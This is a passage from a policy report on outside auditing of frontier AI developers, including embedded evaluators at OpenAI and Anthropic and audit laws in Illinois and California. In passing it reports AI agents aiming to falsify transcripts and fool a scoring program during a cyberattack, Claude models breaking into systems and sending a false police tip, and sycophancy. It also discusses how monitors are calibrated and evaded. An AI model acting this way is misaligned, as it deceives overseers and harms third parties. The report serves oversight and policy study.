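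Private interviews are the clearest difference between the two companies. If Apollo's evaluators are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a manager would have little reason to approach the evaluators. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no evaluator can read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

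In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had promised. He said OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still under way. Chen said evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

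Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far apart the two sides are. If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could say only whether that part of training rewarded subversion. It could not test the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because training records do not cover internal use. Nightingale thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

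Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House pledge, but a company could meet it with a short visit from an outside auditor.

### Objections to embedding

Some critics expect evaluators to identify with their hosts after months in the same building. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and a process developed over decades (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag).

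Rotating the evaluation team would help prevent capture, but the evaluator would lose knowledge. METR's view of the bottlenecks on Anthropic's research changed several times in 11 weeks, and a new team would have had to start again. An evaluator could instead replace two of its six people every few months. METR's November work criticised Anthropic's public report in the same month that the company planned to sell shares, which is some evidence against capture. But METR takes no fee, so its behaviour is weak evidence about evaluators with more to lose.

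Faculty's independence is much harder to defend. Anthropic will pay for its work directly, and Faculty's owner, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic says standards for funding evaluators are not settled and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Until those exist, Faculty's favourable findings deserve less weight than its critical ones.

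Deep access can also mean that more of an audit is kept secret, as the November redactions showed. Unannounced access would change what the evaluator sees, but the limits on what it may publish would remain. Publishing a verdict on each claim helps somewhat, since readers learn which claims the evaluator upheld and which it could not assess. If Apollo fails to reach a conclusion, legislators and customers would know exactly what to ask for if its report named the missing records.

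Krell's main objection is that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss problems in the areas they never reach. The arithmetic supports him. Six people working eight hours a day for four months have about 4,100 hours, enough to read about 82 million tokens at 50 hours per million if they did nothing else. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens, and at 4 million each, the team could read about 20 of them.

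Checking a narrow, well-chosen claim takes far fewer people than auditing a whole company, and a random sample of records can support conclusions about the ones nobody read. A small team can therefore be enough if its conclusions are modest. The shortage of evaluators also means that METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods would affect what the public knows about both companies.

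Evaluators who cannot read everything have to use AI to read for them. In a small example of this reliance, Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics in his estimate but no second person did. An embedded evaluator may find it especially hard to avoid the host's own models, because sending confidential transcripts to another developer's model would leak them. At Anthropic, evaluators would then depend on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models, as Anthropic did in its own searches.

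An evaluator could reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a secure computer inside the host company. Such models are less capable than the best closed ones, so they might miss more misconduct. The evaluator could measure the difference by hiding known examples of misconduct among ordinary transcripts and counting how many each model flags. If the open model flagged 60 of 100 examples and the host's model flagged 90, the evaluator could run both and have people read the transcripts that only one of them flagged.

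## What audit laws require

Outside evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation, which either company could withdraw. A law can require developers to admit evaluators and can set terms that the two sides now negotiate case by case, such as what an auditor may see and who may remove material from its report. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a comprehensive law on the most advanced AI models. Only the Illinois law requires yearly outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

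### Which rules require an audit

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three state laws share a core template. Each requires large developers to adopt a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

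| Rule | Does a developer have to undergo an outside audit? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Signed July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No | Signed 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | No yearly audit | Enacted |
| California SB 813 | No; the state will designate qualified auditors | Signed September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No; auditors must register with the state | Signed September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
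| Federal FRONTIER Act | It would require testing of models | A bill in Congress |
| White House accord | Six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one of these auditors. Developers still have a reason to do so, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

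The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, backs it and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has called for a committee vote. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, so a federal law that required only testing would not replace the Illinois audits.

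### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the most detailed of these audit rules. The table compares it with California's two audit laws.

| Feature | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train | Any company that wants an audit |
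| Standard | The act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether the developer follows its own | State law, as reflected in the company's internal controls |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | SB 813 grants none |
| Who selects and pays the auditor | The developer | The company may do both |
| Advance notice | No rule | No rule in SB 813 |
| Causes of incidents | No duty to investigate | No duty to investigate in SB 813 |
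| Who sees the results | The public, after redactions | The audited company; designated auditors also report to the state on their methods and funding |

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the response to incidents, and the dangers of models used only inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

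The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its written commitments, and has no duty to judge whether those commitments are adequate. Suppose one company promises to monitor every AI agent it uses internally and monitors 95% of them, while another promises to monitor agents "where appropriate" and monitors 20%. An auditor could report a deviation at the first company and none at the second.

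The act also gives developers a reason to promise less. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one if it covers all ten subjects. A developer can also change a promise it finds too burdensome, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Compliance checks could still catch oversights like many of those in 2026. If Anthropic had promised in its framework to screen continuously for dangerous material, an auditor would have had good reason to check the logs and might have found the eleven-month gap in its classifier.

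The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. METR and Redwood Research could not examine such questions in the Hugging Face investigation. The assessment also covers contractors, which matters because an outside partner built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened.

The act's ban on misleading safety statements gives the auditor another way to look beyond the framework. The yearly audit covers the ban because it is in the same part of the act as the framework rules. An auditor in Illinois might have to decide whether a barely true claim, like Anthropic's in August about the speed of its research, was materially misleading, and would need the figures behind the claim to do so. The developer would have a defence if it had made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

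The auditor's main verdict is whether the developer "substantially complied", and the auditor must also describe "material" deviations. The act defines neither term. If a monitoring system failed for two weeks in a year, one auditor might call that a material deviation and another might consider the resulting 96% coverage substantial compliance.

Auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for AI developers. California may supply some. SB 813 gives its Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, to publish criteria for auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), Newsom has ordered the agency to finish by 1 May 2027, which would give Illinois auditors eight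 months to study the criteria.

### What the auditor can see

The right to "all materials reasonably necessary" is broader than the access METR had in some of its reviews. It includes the full text of everything the developer published with redactions. But the act does not mention interviews with staff or permission to run a model. A developer could argue that "materials" means only documents, while an auditor could argue that it includes logs and the models themselves. An audit limited to documents would probably reach no higher than AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. Broad access to logs, systems and staff could bring it closer to AAL-2.

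The act also does not specify who settles such a dispute. The auditor's best protection is that its report must describe the information it reviewed, so the auditor can tell readers there what the developer refused to provide.

A developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises. These are reasonable security precautions, but they can make findings hard to repeat. For example, an auditor that reads 3,000 transcripts on site can report the number of failures it found. If it has no list of those transcripts, a second auditor could draw a new sample but not check the original count.

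The act also sets no minimum length for an audit, whereas the European Union's code of practice recommends one for most model evaluations.

### Choosing the auditor and the date

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor but may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of advanced models.

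These rules resemble those in Gujarat before the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, when factories chose and paid their auditors. Gujarat limited how long an audit firm could keep a client, but Illinois does not. Illinois also doesn't assign auditors randomly or backcheck their work. The published report may make Illinois auditors more careful, because outsiders can compare it with later events.

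The act does not define "financial interests", so how strictly it bans them will depend on interpretation. The ban might not cover METR's free credits from OpenAI, or the business group that Faculty's owner, Accenture, runs with Anthropic, though either could influence an auditor.

California's rule is wider. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says an auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended the ban on accepting a job to 12 months after the audit. Without that waiting period, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer soon after the audit has a reason to soften its criticism.

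No rule in Illinois stops a developer from agreeing the date and subjects of an audit with the auditor months ahead. Since the developer signs the contract, it will always know that an audit is coming. Whether this matters depends on whether the auditor judges compliance on one day or over the whole year, which the act doesn't specify. If the auditor samples logs from all twelve months, preparing for the visit gains the developer little. But the act doesn't require developers to keep those logs, though it does require them to keep the unredacted audit report and anything they redact.

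### Incidents and their causes

The Illinois audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks. The duty to report incidents is in a different part, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident on time. The auditor would look at incidents mainly to see whether the developer followed the procedure in its framework.

If the auditor finds a material deviation from the developer's framework, it must explain the deviation and its rationale. This is the closest the act comes to requiring the auditor to identify a cause. The explanation could reveal, for example, that staff skipped a test because a deadline was near. But a developer can have an incident without deviating from its framework, and in that case the requirement doesn't apply.

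Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a short description. The state must review the report, but the act doesn't require anyone to find the cause and creates no investigator with powers like those of the NTSB.

The definition would also leave out most of the 2026 incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk that results in actual harm also counts. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

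The break-ins by Anthropic's Claude would probably not have counted, because Claude misread its situation and persisted but was not known to have deceived Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Many of OpenAI's agents aimed to falsify their transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the scoring program the agents aimed to fool was neither a control nor monitoring.

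A wider definition of a reportable incident and a shorter deadline might have alerted the state before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the attack began. If that alert had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to the state by 30 June. California's present 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, the second day of the attack. Officials would still have had to recognize the alert's importance from a short description, and OpenAI's own staff had not recognized it. Deadlines also don't help with incidents that a developer has not yet noticed, such as Anthropic's January break-in.

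Illinois protects some employees who report dangers to the state agency, the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues, but the auditor is not on that list. The protection covers only staff responsible for critical safety incidents, though the state's general whistleblower law may protect others. Given the dismissals at OpenAI, a plain statement that staff may speak to the auditor would have been useful.

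Lawsuits could expose some causes of safety failures that these laws do not require anyone to look for. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, which might show why warnings at OpenAI did not reach its leaders. But lawyers look for evidence of who is liable rather than for every cause, and a settlement could keep the documents private.

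### Redactions and fines

A developer in Illinois has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and justify it as far as secrecy allows.

The developer chooses what to redact, and the act does not provide for independent review of those choices. Anthropic could probably have defended its November redactions under this rule as protection of trade secrets and public safety. The agency and the attorney general may see the report on request, but the developer may make the same kinds of redactions in their copy. If California decides to require audits, it could avoid this problem by giving regulators the full text under a duty of confidentiality.

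The fines are small relative to company revenue. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit duty applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that minimum.

If an audit is certain and has a 50% chance of catching a lapse, a $1 million fine makes it worthwhile for a developer to maintain a safeguard that costs up to $500,000 a year. In the earlier example, monitoring cost $10 million a year, so the penalty would have to be above $20 million. Illinois could reach that sum only by proving at least eight separate violations, with fines of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other seven. A developer that refused to hire an auditor would risk no more than $1 million the first time, which may be less than the audit costs.

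The published findings may therefore matter more than the fines. Customers and investors can punish a company much more severely than Illinois can, if the auditor reports the failure and the developer does not redact it.

### California's November proposals

In September, Newsom asked four experts, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman, whether California should go further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the questions included whether to place auditors permanently inside developers and whether to have outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments.

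Under their recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, the state would set minimum safety requirements for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test and verify compliance during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The company in the example that monitored 20% of its agents could then fail its audit if the state required 90%.

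State standards are hard to set because someone has to know that a figure such as 90% is right, and AI systems change faster than most regulations. An earlier draft of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly analysis, allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law, but the final text omits that option. The working groups that will help identify standards under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have the necessary knowledge, but their employers will have to meet the standards.

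The experts also want California to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or lack expertise. They suggest the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. State assignment would reduce that pressure more than licensing would. Licensing could also shrink the already small pool of auditors, at least at first.

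Other proposals would help auditors to detect failures and explain them:

- Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who may be freer to speak than current staff.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a figure that auditors could compare with data-centre records.

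One proposal would fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The surcharge would raise nothing from auditors such as METR that charge no fees, and it would make every paid audit more expensive, which could discourage companies from buying more thorough audits than the law requires. Funding the project another way would avoid this problem.

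None of this is law yet. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin writes that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the plan. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, considers a court challenge a bigger risk to it than a federal law overriding it.

### How an earlier mandate worked

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

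Under Illinois's law, a well-funded company with revenue below $500 million could train a very capable model without needing an audit. The law's focus on catastrophic risk also excludes many ordinary failures. The audit would not have covered the sycophantic version of GPT-4o or the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

The comparison is imperfect because a city has many employers, while only a few companies train the most advanced models. Illinois will publish a list of registered large developers, so a journalist could check in an afternoon which of them have posted an audit. The list will omit any developer that wrongly decides the law does not apply to it, but the industry is small enough that a missing name will be easy to notice. The AI audits will also be harder to do, because a hiring tool performs one task, while auditing a general-purpose model may require expertise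 in cybersecurity, biology and company management.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors can then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Anthropic corrected its answer about chain-of-thought training after METR questioned it, but a company that sees its auditor as a legal threat may have its lawyers write the answers.

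Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. A legislature could address both concerns by making a basic audit compulsory and letting developers invite evaluators to investigate further. The compulsory audit would cover companies that would never invite an outsider, and voluntary investigations could continue under terms that encourage staff to be open.
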